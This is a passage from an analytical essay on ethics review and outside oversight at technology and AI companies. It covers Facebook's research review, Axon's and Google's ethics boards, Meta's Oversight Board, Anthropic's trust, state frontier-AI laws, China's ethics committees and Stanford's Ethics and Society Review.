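Meyer thought nobody could judge the 2014 reforms without knowing who the reviewers were and how they worked. She was equally worried that the reforms would block useful research, and asked whether the company's data scientists could appeal. She feared that companies were copying an "unhealthy system" from universities. Schroepfer's statement that Facebook should have considered non-experimental methods also alarmed her, because a randomised experiment is the best way to learn what causes what and need not be riskier than passive observation. If a company stops experimenting,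 its users are still exposed to the product, but nobody learns how it affects them.

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, was more favourable. In its *Examining Ethics, Privacy, and Research Reviews*, Polonetsky, its chief executive, called Jackman and Kanerva's paper a "valuable model" for other researchers. He was praising a written design, since neither the Forum nor the company presented any measurements of the design's results.

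### Consumer subject review boards

In 2013, before the emotional contagion study became public, the law professor Ryan Calo proposed that each company have a consumer subject review board, a small committee with varied expertise that would apply principles fixed in advance. He pointed out that a company could experiment on thousands of consumers for profit without any of the duties that a university researcher faces. He did not want to impose the full academic system, because "Firms must operate at speed and scale, protect trade secrets, and satisfy investors."

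In 2015 the White House included a version of the idea, called privacy review boards, in a draft privacy bill that Congress never passed. A board could have let a company use personal data in unexpected ways without new consent, if getting consent was impractical and the benefits outweighed the risks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would have set minimum requirements for the boards and approved or rejected each one. Consumer groups thought the bill gave companies too much freedom to judge their own risks, while industry complained of red tape.

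Polonetsky and colleagues tried to make the idea workable for both large and small companies. They wanted the boards to consider fairness and discrimination as well as privacy, and to cover charities and political campaigns. A company could choose either an internal board or an external one with formal reporting duties and regulatory oversight. An external board's approval would create a presumption that the project was legitimate, while an internal board's approval would count only as evidence if someone later challenged the project. A company using an internal board would also have to keep detailed records for regulators.

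A company would get less legal protection from a board it controlled than from an external one, which is a sensible answer to Kimberly Krawiec's worry about cosmetic compliance. But external boards would know less about the business, might be unable to follow a project after approval, and could receive more proposals than they could handle. Companies would also hesitate to show them trade secrets.

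The three lawyers also proposed a way to weigh a project. The company scores the value of the benefit, multiplies it by the chance of achieving it, and compares the result with the risk that remains after safeguards. Suppose a benefit scores 80, with a 50 per cent chance of success, and removing names from the data cuts the risk from 60 to 30. The project passes, because

80 × 0.5 = 40, which is more than 30.

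If the true chance of success is 25 per cent, the benefit is worth only 20 and the project should fail review. The people who want to run the project are likely to supply the estimate, and the scores are also matters of judgement. Records of past predictions would help an auditor check the estimates. If a company had predicted a 50 per cent chance of success for 40 projects and only ten succeeded, the auditor would have good reason to distrust its next prediction. Facebook's public description included no such audit.

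### Internal research on harm, 2021 to 2026

Much of what outsiders have since learned about the company's research came from a leak and lawsuits. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal documents to Congress and the press. Hughes (2026), in *Haugen's Meta leak palpable in New Mexico trial, despite her not testifying*, describes the disclosure as a turning point that drew regulators' attention to Meta, Facebook's parent company, which took that name in 2021.

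That September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asked senior managers whether the company should stop studying harm to its users' mental health, as Hughes and Swift (2026) reported in *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show*. According to Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta’s Social-Issue Research*, the options were to centralise sensitive research, outsource it or disband some teams, and the discussion favoured centralising it. Meta replied that it remained committed to transparent research. The emails show only that managers considered stopping. Centralising could have protected confidential data, kept awkward findings from other employees, or both.

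Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes unredacted internal documents that are now public. They indicate that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study its effects on teenagers' health and set a goal of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to worsening mental health.

State governments made a related accusation in court, claiming that Meta's own research had linked Instagram to depression, anxiety and poor body image among young people while the company played down the danger in public (Fortune, *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement*, 2026). Meta denied the allegations (Michigan Public, 2026). In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against the company in separate cases (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The larger case ended in August, when Meta agreed to pay 47 states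 up to about $17 billion, so no jury decided whether it had hidden its research from them.

Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta data analyst defended secrecy before a Tennessee jury, arguing that people would misinterpret and misrepresent published user research, as had happened after a famous leak. This worry is reasonable for a few slides taken out of context, but it is a weaker reason to withhold a complete study, because readers who can see the methods are better able to correct a misleading account of the findings.

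None of these disputes shows how well the five-person review group worked. Its job was to decide whether a proposed study could begin, while the court cases were mostly about whether the company wanted to study a harm at all and what it told the public once it knew the answer. The news reports of these cases do not describe the group's votes or any study it changed. The evidence would fit reviewers who treated every participant scrupulously while executives ignored the findings, but it would also fit reviewers who approved everything without thought.

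But the cases reveal a limit in the design, because a group that can only stop research cannot make a company investigate a danger or act on what it finds. Managers who would rather not know might even welcome the group's refusal. Lawsuits give them more reason to avoid research on harm, because it may later become evidence against the company. Jennifer Arlen made a similar argument about internal investigations of crime. The features at issue in the states' case, such as endless scrolling and notifications, are also the kind of product change that a research lead might have approved alone.

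The settlement provides for much more outside scrutiny than Facebook's review process did. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal messages, and can report concerns directly to a committee of state attorneys general, according to Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's teen social media settlement*. Meta and the committee must agree on the auditor. The audit covers the changes Meta promised, such as time limits for teenagers, but not the ethics of its research in general.

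According to CyberInsider, the settlement also creates an independent research foundation, and Meta says it will give the foundation data from users who agree to share it. Asking for consent meets the main objection to the 2012 experiment, but teenagers who agree may differ from those who refuse, perhaps in how heavily they use the platforms. The foundation will also depend on Meta for any experiment on the scale of Kramer's, because only the company can change what hundreds of thousands of people see in their feeds.

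## Ethics boards and safety oversight at AI companies, 2018 to 2026

The five people who reviewed Facebook's research all worked for Facebook. Two other technology companies invited outsiders. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018, and Google announced an advisory council in 2019. Neither body could stop a product. Google's council never met. Axon's board advised the company for four years before most of its members resigned.

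### Google's council

On 26 March 2019 Google introduced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on hard cases under the AI principles it had published the year before. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named eight members, including a privacy economist, a philosopher and a former US deputy secretary of state. They would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. In the announcement, Google did not give the council a vote on any product or commit to responding to its advice.

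One of the eight was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands of Google employees signed an open letter demanding her removal and calling her views "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. The privacy economist, Alessandro Acquisti, had pulled out within a week of the launch, which Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* describes as declining the invitation. On 4 April, nine days after the launch, Google dissolved the council, explaining that it "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment and that the company would find other ways of getting outside opinions.

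Joanna Bryson, another member, regretted the council's end in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019). She wrote that the members would have spent a whole day at their first meeting testing a draft policy on face recognition, and that the Google staff who discussed the technology with her seemed profoundly disturbed by what it could do. A company that wanted a council only for show would have had little reason to give it an unfinished policy. But Bryson knew only what Google had told the members to expect, and nobody can say whether Google would have changed the draft. Google's employees, who had no formal role in ethics review, influenced the company more that spring than the council did.

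### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon's board is much better documented. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes eleven members with backgrounds in computing, privacy, civil liberties and police work, whose job was to advise the company, not to approve its products. Axon chose the first members, and the board suggested later ones. Each member could receive $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two full meetings, or $15,000 in all. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a New York University centre that drafted the board's agendas and reports. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board.

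In return for board members' advice, Axon promised in writing to let the board discuss any new police technology with substantial ethical risks, and to consult it again before launching a product that raised ethical concerns. Axon also promised to explain how its algorithms worked and what data it had trained them on. Employees could take worries to a board member who acted as ombudsperson.

Members of Axon's ethics board signed confidentiality agreements that let them discuss a product only after Axon had made it public. If Axon dropped a product before then, they could not talk about it. This was a reasonable way to get candid answers from engineers, but it also hid some of the best possible evidence that the board worked, because outsiders would never hear about bad ideas it had stopped early.

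More than 40 civil rights and civil liberties groups wrote to Axon's ethics board when it first met. They wanted it to rule out live face recognition on body cameras, and warned that the board would have no legitimacy without people from heavily policed communities. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon invited to join declined, some because of the confidentiality terms.

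The board spent more time on face recognition than on any other product. In June 2019, it concluded that the technology was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, partly because it made more mistakes with women, young people and people of colour. It asked Axon not to develop face matching, which compares a face with a database of known people. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, agreed that the company would not sell the feature on its cameras "at this time", Complex reported.

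It is hard to know how much the board changed here. Axon had already told the board that no employee was working on face matching for a product, so the company mainly gave up the option to develop it. Other technology companies also paused sales of face recognition to police after public protest, and Axon might have done the same without a board. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) provides stronger evidence. It credits the board with getting Axon to withdraw a new tool for collecting data from social media. This was a larger concession because Axon had already built the tool. However, the members were judging their own influence, and they did not describe what Axon would otherwise have done.

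After a six-year pause, Axon began testing face recognition in December 2025 on the body cameras of about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. The software looked for 6,341 people whom the police had flagged as dangerous or likely to escape, and another 724 with serious warrants. Officers did not see the matches, which other staff analysed later at the station. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) wrote that Axon had paused in 2019 because the technology was not ready for responsible use, but that he now considered it accurate enough to try outside the laboratory.

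Friedman replied that Axon should publish its evaluations, and that neither police departments nor their suppliers should make this decision alone. The 2019 report supports his second point. It set two conditions: better and more equal accuracy, and approval through an open democratic process. A field trial can help meet only the first. Edmonton's police were legally required to submit a privacy assessment to Alberta's information commissioner, but they submitted it on the day they announced the trial, so the requirement did no more to delay the cameras than the board's earlier advice did.

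### The vote on armed drones

In 2021 Axon told its ethics board about Project ION, a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot and fire remotely. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes more than a year of work on it. The board considered only the use it found most persuasive, in which an officer would otherwise have to shoot an armed person because it would be too dangerous to get within a Taser's 25-foot range.

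Members first designed the safest trial they could. A supervisor would have to unlock the weapon before each use, elected legislators would have to authorise the programme, and no drone could fire on its own. Axon also agreed to fund a review of research on whether Tasers reduce police violence. The findings were mixed. One study in Chicago found that use of force rose by 10 per cent after officers received Tasers and that gun use did not fall, although force later declined when Axon changed its training. A British study found 23 per cent more force on shifts with Taser-equipped officers, but the police had not chosen those officers at random.

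In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against even this trial. The minority pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and thought the safeguards were good enough to try the weapon in a few cities. The majority doubted that the safeguards would work across some 18,000 police agencies, many of which fail to enforce their existing rules. It also worried that an "enforcement-focused approach" would draw money away from mental health teams, and that rivals would sell similar drones without the safeguards. A board under the Common Rule would have had to leave such long-range effects out of its assessment of risk. For supporters of flexible review, this is one of the best examples of board members fitting their method to the product.

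On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith nevertheless announced that Axon would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The company had told the board only shortly beforehand. Members had never evaluated the use of drones in schools, and they doubted that a Taser would work on an attacker in body armour. Friedman said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), "I begged Rick not to go public". Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June.

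Smith had defended the announcement as a contribution to public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). After the resignations he paused the project and told Police Magazine that a Taser drone in schools was "an idea, not a product". This is a weak defence, because Axon had promised to consult the board on technologies it was still considering. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* quotes him regretting that members had left before the company could hear and address their technical questions.

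The vote did not stop Axon, but the resignations did for a while, probably because they made news, though members can resign only once. In September 2022 Axon created a new advisory council under one of its executive vice presidents. A year later, The Markup found that the council had published no reports and that the old board's reports were no longer on Axon's website. By then Axon had bought a military drone maker but had not shipped any armed drones. Ryan Calo, who proposed consumer subject review boards in 2013 and was one of the nine who resigned, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop".

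### The charge of ethics washing

In a 2018 essay, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, Ben Wagner argued that technology companies were promoting ethics as a substitute for law because they could choose which principles to adopt and nobody could enforce them. He proposed six tests for a serious commitment. A company should involve outsiders early and regularly, have someone independent oversee the results, and explain its decisions. It should also keep a stable list of standards and justify its choice of them, avoid using ethics to replace human rights, and say what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

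Google's council would have met at most the first test. Axon's board met more of them because it published its reasoning and a framework for judging products. But Axon faced no consequences under the agreement when it ignored its promise to consult the board, so Wagner's concern about enforcement applies here.

Elettra Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), which gave the debate its best-known terms, describes companies using the word "ethics" to support deregulation and self-regulation while offering only a shallow appearance of ethical behaviour. Parviainen's *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics* makes a related economic argument, portraying large companies as buyers of virtue and university ethics laboratories as their suppliers.

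But Bietti also warned against "ethics bashing", which means treating all ethics and moral philosophy as trivial because companies misuse them. Moral philosophy is a way of examining arrangements, including self-regulation, and a philosopher may well conclude that a company needs legal regulation more than an ethics committee. Axon, for example, may have wanted its ethics board for its reputation, but that doesn't weaken the board majority's argument against armed drones, which legislators can use. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, adds that criticizing AI can become a way for the rest of us to avoid responsibility for the values these systems embody.

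A company's motives are difficult to prove, and counting the words it publishes does not help much. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, examined 454 documents that OpenAI published between 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 of the 424 web articles used "ethics" or a related word. In 2024 "ethics" appeared seven times, and "safe" or "safety" 687 times. Of 52 research articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", seven used the word "ethics". The researchers connect this to ethics washing, but a company that wanted to look ethical would presumably use the word more often. OpenAI may use "safety" for the same purpose, or it may simply have been writing about safety. A word count cannot distinguish these explanations or show how OpenAI reviews its products.

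### Staff who run ethics programmes

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed "ethics owners", the employees responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies. They found that ethics owners had to work within three beliefs common in the industry: that talented engineers are best placed to solve ethical problems, that technology can fix most things, and that a company can do only what the market rewards. Ethics owners therefore tended to produce procedures, such as checklists and reviews, that fitted into existing product development. Wilfley and colleagues summarise the finding as responsibility becoming process management instead of a moral constraint.

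Sanna Ali and colleagues, one of whom worked at Google, interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into products. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) reports that company policies, practices and results were disconnected from one another, for three reasons. Teams cared most about launching on time. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethical improvement is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff needed to get anything done. Workers who objected to a product took a personal risk, which was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds.

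Both studies describe sincere people with little authority, so the review they carry out is closer to ritual than to a deliberate show. Neither study tracked a set of products to measure how often ethics staff changed them. Interviews with ethics staff may also miss cases where an engineer quietly fixed a problem after a short conversation.

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, defines ethics suppression as ethical oversight that formally exists but has little effect on decisions. Unlike ethics washing, it requires no intent to deceive. Frimpong theorizes that competition shortens the time for review and shifts authority to people who want to launch. Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft on five points, including whether reviewers could influence a launch and whether staff could get a concern heard, and found signs of suppression at all four.

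The method gives that result only weak support. Frimpong coded the material alone, using public documents and news reports but no interviews or internal records. All the companies chosen faced strong competition and had a known ethics controversy, so the study has no company with weak competition for comparison. Microsoft showed less visible conflict than Google or OpenAI, yet Frimpong counted it as evidence that mature programmes are at risk. If both conflict and its absence count as support for the theory, it is hard to see what would refute it. The study is more useful as a list of things to check, such as whether a review team has ever delayed a launch.

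### Meta's Oversight Board

Some companies have given outsiders formal power. Facebook, now Meta, created the Oversight Board and began sending it cases in 2020. The board hears appeals about posts that the company has removed or left up. Meta funds it through a trust so that managers cannot cut off its money after an unwelcome decision. Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out a decision on a particular post unless doing so could break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general policies. Meta must respond to those recommendations publicly but may reject them.

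The board's binding ruling on Donald Trump's account required Facebook to settle on a penalty but left the choice of penalty to the company. Facebook had suspended the account indefinitely in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. That May the board upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook could not leave it open-ended, and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook set a term of two years.

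The board's power is real but covers a very small part of Meta's business. By its own account, it received more than a million appeals from users in 2021, decided 20 cases and overturned Meta in 14 of them. Those 14 rulings directly affected fewer than one appeal in 50,000. The board's policy recommendations can affect far more people, but Meta may refuse them. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The board later criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily, without public information on any human rights assessment, but had no power to reverse them.

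### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to elect a majority of its directors. The directors can replace the chief executive, so the trust could in principle change the company's whole approach to safety. But the trust does not review models or make individual decisions for the company, so a trustee who objected to a release would have to persuade the directors or wait to choose new ones.

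Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and Fortune reported the terms in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Trustees may not directly hold company stock, which removes one reason to favour profit over caution. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except the election of those directors. The founders lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

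The strength of the trust depends heavily on who can amend it. When Anthropic first described the arrangement in 2023, it said that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, as a safeguard in case the trust worked badly. If the same kind of vote still applies and counts the founders' share, outside investors, who together hold only 49.9 per cent, cannot weaken the trust without the founders. The trust would then rely mainly on the founders for protection, although they are also the people it would most need to restrain if they changed their minds about safety.

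Nobody has published evidence that the trust changed a decision about a model. It may still make managers more careful, because they know who elects the board.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside oversight depends on what insiders are allowed to tell outsiders. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

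The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

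Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reason to restrict who receives details of an unreleased model, and staff might break that restriction while doing work that made the model safer. The main question is whether the researchers shared something that a reasonable policy would have kept from METR, or whether OpenAI enforced a vague policy against people whose findings were inconvenient. Answering it would require the policy, the messages and a comparison with how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rule. Whichever side is right, an evaluator that needs a company's permission to work learns less if employees are afraid to answer its questions. Ali had found the same personal risk among ethics staff in interviews three years earlier.

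### State laws on frontier AI

In 2023, several AI companies began voluntarily publishing safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. A company could revise or ignore its framework, much as Axon ignored its promise to consult. Three American states have now turned parts of this practice into law for the largest developers. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by The Paypers, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describe the main duties.

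| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

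New York's law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, but it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom the fine alone is a small threat.

California's law lets a developer decide most of what goes into its framework, but the developer must then follow it and can face a penalty for misleading the public about whether it has. This keeps some of the flexibility that supporters of voluntary review value, since each company can choose tests that suit its models. It may also encourage companies to promise less, because a company that commits to twelve specific tests can break the law by skipping one, while a violation is much harder to prove if the company commits only to "appropriate testing." The law does not require an ethics board, or anyone outside the company, to approve a model before release.

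The whistleblower rules protect certain employees who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with power to act. In a dispute like the one at OpenAI, they would not cover a report to an outside evaluator such as METR.

Illinois goes furthest, because its auditors will look inside the company. They could still miss important problems if they check only procedures. Certifiers for the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme checked management systems rather than emissions. An auditor of an AI company could similarly confirm that a safety committee met every month without learning whether it ever delayed a model.

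No one has yet measured what these laws have achieved. By early December 2026, California's had been in force for only eleven months, and the other two had not taken effect. Incident reports should eventually provide the kind of data that research ethics committees never collected, but a rise in reports could mean more accidents, more models in use or companies reporting more honestly.

### China's ethics committees

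China has gone further than the American states by requiring ethics committees. The science ministry and nine other state bodies issued the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)* in 2023, and they took effect that December. The measures cover universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that work in fields such as medicine, the life sciences and AI. These organisations must set up an ethics committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas, so a firm that only uses AI for routine work does not automatically need one.

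A committee needs at least seven members, including scientific experts, people with a background in ethics or law, and someone from outside the organisation. It can approve a project, require changes or refuse it. The review is required and binding, like an American IRB's, but it applies more widely. An AI project can need review because of its possible effect on society even if it has no human participants, and private funding does not exempt it.

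Some projects also need a second review by experts whom the authorities arrange. These include algorithms that can mobilise the public or guide social opinion, highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk, and human-machine systems that strongly influence people's behaviour or emotions. The second review offers some protection against a committee that is too close to its employer. But reviewing algorithms that can mobilise the public or guide opinion could serve political control as easily as it protects users, and a committee that disagrees with the state's idea of harm would find it hard to object.

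Organisations must register their committees on a national platform and report on the committees' work every year. These records can show that a company has an active committee, but not whether any product became safer.

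## Review tied to grants and publication at universities and AI conferences, 2020 to 2026

No ethics committee reads the plans for most AI research at American universities. A team that trains a model on existing data usually has no human participants as the Common Rule defines them, and under that rule an IRB that did read the plan should not count possible long-range effects on society as risks. The United States has no law like China's to fill this gap. But researchers need grants and publications, and since 2020 some funders and conferences have required them to answer ethical questions to get either.

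Other countries' committees have more freedom to consider wider effects, but they don't always use it. In *Pushing the Limits*, Gold and Purves (2026) read the research ethics policies of 22 leading British universities to see whether environmental damage from heavy computing could trigger ethics review. Thirteen mentioned the environment, mostly in vague terms, and the majority still focused on ethical risks to human participants and their data.

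The best-documented attempt to widen review began with a rejected grant application at Stanford University. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist, recalled in Stanford's *Q&A* that Debra Satz, a philosopher on the same application, had written in an email that IRBs looked at risks to human subjects rather than to human society. Bernstein and Satz designed a review of risks to society with the political scientist Margaret Levi and the bioethicist David Magnus. They started it in 2020 at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which gives grants to the university's researchers. It is now called the Ethics and Society Review (ESR).

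### From statement to grant at Stanford

An applicant begins by writing a statement of about a page to go with the grant proposal. Under Stanford HAI's original instructions (*HAI Seed Grants 2020*), the first part described the project's risks to the society it was aimed at, to groups within that society, and to the rest of the world. The second part set out principles that anyone in the field should follow to reduce those risks, and the design decisions that would put the principles into practice. For example, if a medical algorithm might work badly for Black patients, the applicant could propose that researchers audit all such algorithms for bias, then explain how the team would collect data for its own audit. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that they asked for the second part because some applicants had named a risk and then simply argued that it was unlikely.

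HAI judges the proposals' scientific merit in its usual way and sends the ESR only those it wants to fund. Two members of the ESR's faculty panel read each proposal, one from roughly the same field and one from another. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5, but the applicant never sees the score. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. In the first year, its members came from departments including history, anthropology, medicine and computer science.

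Every applicant receives the comments without the readers' names. Some don't have to do anything more, but others must reply. One of the panel's chairs handles that correspondence to avoid souring relations between colleagues. The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, and applicants can add promises to their statement during this time. The panel then sends HAI a recommendation, and HAI releases the money.

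No law requires Stanford to run this review, but applicants must go through it to get a grant, much as anyone who wanted a Public Health Service grant had to go through committee review from 1966. The panel cannot refuse a grant itself. HAI makes the final decision, and its leaders settle any case where the panel and the applicants can't agree. Bernstein and colleagues answer the worry that the process threatens academic freedom by pointing out that applicants who dislike it can look for money elsewhere. They accept that this answer would be weaker if many funders adopted the same process.

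They also saw an advantage in working without legal requirements. Complex regulations can make an IRB's work merely for show, they wrote, while a panel "unencumbered by regulatory requirements" could change its methods as it learned. For example, the panel asked a team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities. The team replied that communities near an ice sheet don't see more sea level change than anyone else, and the panel dropped the matter. A team member told an interviewer that if the panel had insisted, the team would have been "servicing a bureaucratic process".

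Two other projects show how much the panel could get applicants to promise. In one, six professors planned to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools might use the software to replace teachers and whose data it would learn from. It also noted that software rewarded for keeping students on a course might learn to concentrate on those who were easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out. The professors promised to design for classrooms with a teacher present, to test the software with diverse groups of students, and to work with experts in educational equity throughout.

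The panel got less from a team building a sensor to detect stress at work. The applicants knew that oppressive employers might use it to watch their staff, but their reply addressed data protection, not what would happen once a company sold the device. They eventually promised to explain the privacy features and their importance in every paper they published. The panel accepted this, although an employer who wants to monitor staff can easily ignore such an explanation.

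### The first-year evaluation

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It asked for replies from all six large projects and ten of the seed projects, and three of those ten had to reply more than once. The panel eventually supported all 41, though at least one member was interested in vetoing several. On 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panel members raised an ethical issue that the applicants had not mentioned.

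Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants. Researchers from 23 projects (66 per cent) responded, and 16 people from 15 projects gave interviews between December 2020 and February 2021. Of the survey respondents, 58 per cent said the review had influenced the design of their project, as did 67 per cent of those who had to reply to the panel. All respondents were willing to go through review again, but 37 per cent of those who did not have to reply would do so only if review were required. Seventy-three per cent thought the review had made public criticism of their project less likely, which benefits the researcher more than society.

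The interviews support a more cautious conclusion. Four of the 16 interviewees could name a concrete change to their research. One of these, an engineer, was considering making privacy the main question of a project on sensors in buildings. Six more thought the review would shape work that had hardly begun. Five saw no effect on their design, and the last had already collected the data that the panel asked about. One engineer who had several exchanges with the panel said the final round felt "a little bit like busy work", because the questions were not going to change the design. So at least one applicant experienced part of the review as a ritual in its first year, even though no regulation required it.

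The sample was small. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, the published version of the study, put the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 58 per cent figure at 37 to 77 per cent. That range allows for chance but not for the 12 projects that did not respond. If 58 per cent of the 23 responding projects were influenced, that is about 13 projects. The share of all 35 could then lie anywhere between

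13 ÷ 35 ≈ 37 per cent, if the review influenced none of the silent projects, and

(13 + 12) ÷ 35 ≈ 71 per cent, if it influenced all of them.

The people surveyed also had reasons to be polite about the review and to say that it had taught them something, because it controlled their funding. All of them led projects that HAI wanted to fund, and many would probably apply again. The organisers reduced this problem by promising confidentiality and using interviewers from outside the panel and the funding programme, though the interviewers also explained that HAI's executive committee would receive a report. Applicants might equally have understated the review's effect, since crediting the panel with improving a project would mean admitting that the project needed improvement.

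The organisers acknowledged that they had not measured anyone's attitudes beforehand, and that a few applicants had chosen the grant programme because it included an ethics review. The survey also could not show whether the research did less harm. It would be easier to check whether applicants kept their promises to the panel. The organisers planned to ask about this in annual reports on the grants, but Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* lists findings, impact, future plans and publications as the contents of the final report, and does not mention the promises.

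### Five years of changes and the problem of growth

Applicants complained most consistently that they wanted more guidance. One compared the statement to starting from a blank page, but worried that a fuller form would become "template-y". The organisers chose to give more guidance in the later instructions, Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*. They asked applicants to set out each risk with a principle for reducing it and a commitment in the research design, and supplied a table of common risks with sample answers. They also told applicants to leave out anything that an IRB would cover, because 14 of the first 35 statements had discussed such matters. They now described the panel as "a coach, not a reviewer", having found that professors tended to criticise proposals as they would a journal article.

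By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). When the organisers classified the risks raised in each project, bias came up in 80 per cent, deliberate misuse in 61 per cent and worsening inequality in 60 per cent. The instructions listed similar risks as examples, which may have raised these figures, since people tend to write about the examples they are given. These may well also be the main risks of AI research at Stanford.

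The sample risks sometimes led researchers to a danger they would otherwise have missed. One team wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic. While reading the samples, the team realised that somebody could use the same tool to design poisons. The researchers promised to monitor its use, and the panel pressed them to do more. After consulting federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, they concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate and voluntarily went back to the panel. The panel then began work on a general framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. This case is better evidence than the survey because the researchers did work that their grant did not depend on.

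HAI still uses the review. Its 2026 call offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000, required a one-page statement, and listed the panel's recommendations among the criteria for choosing winners. The process has stayed small, and its organisers have worried from the start about how growth would affect it. Each proposal has two readers, so 35 proposals need 70 readings, and the 4,000 that Magnus mentioned as a daunting prospect would need 8,000. Bernstein and colleagues thought that staff could sort the proposals first so that faculty read only about half of them, which would still leave 4,000 readings. Four of the people involved wrote in Bioethics Today in 2025 that the key challenge for this kind of review was to grow without becoming "a perfunctory 'ethics checklist.'"

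European research funding suggests that a checklist can be the first step in a longer ethics review. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* reports that everyone who applied to the European Union's research programme filled in an ethics self-assessment. At the European Research Council, which funded part of that programme, staff then looked at proposals without obvious problems, and outside experts screened the rest. Bioethics Today adds that for complex projects the council writes the researchers' promises into the grant contract. Used this way, the checklist helps sort proposals for review, and the contract gives the funder a reason to ask later what the researchers did.

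Funders' questions also shape what applicants write. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues pointed out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) that applicants to bodies such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) have little incentive to mention harm, because the criteria focus on public benefit. The Stanford organisers proposed in 2024 that NSF ask about potential harm in the same part of the application.

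### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

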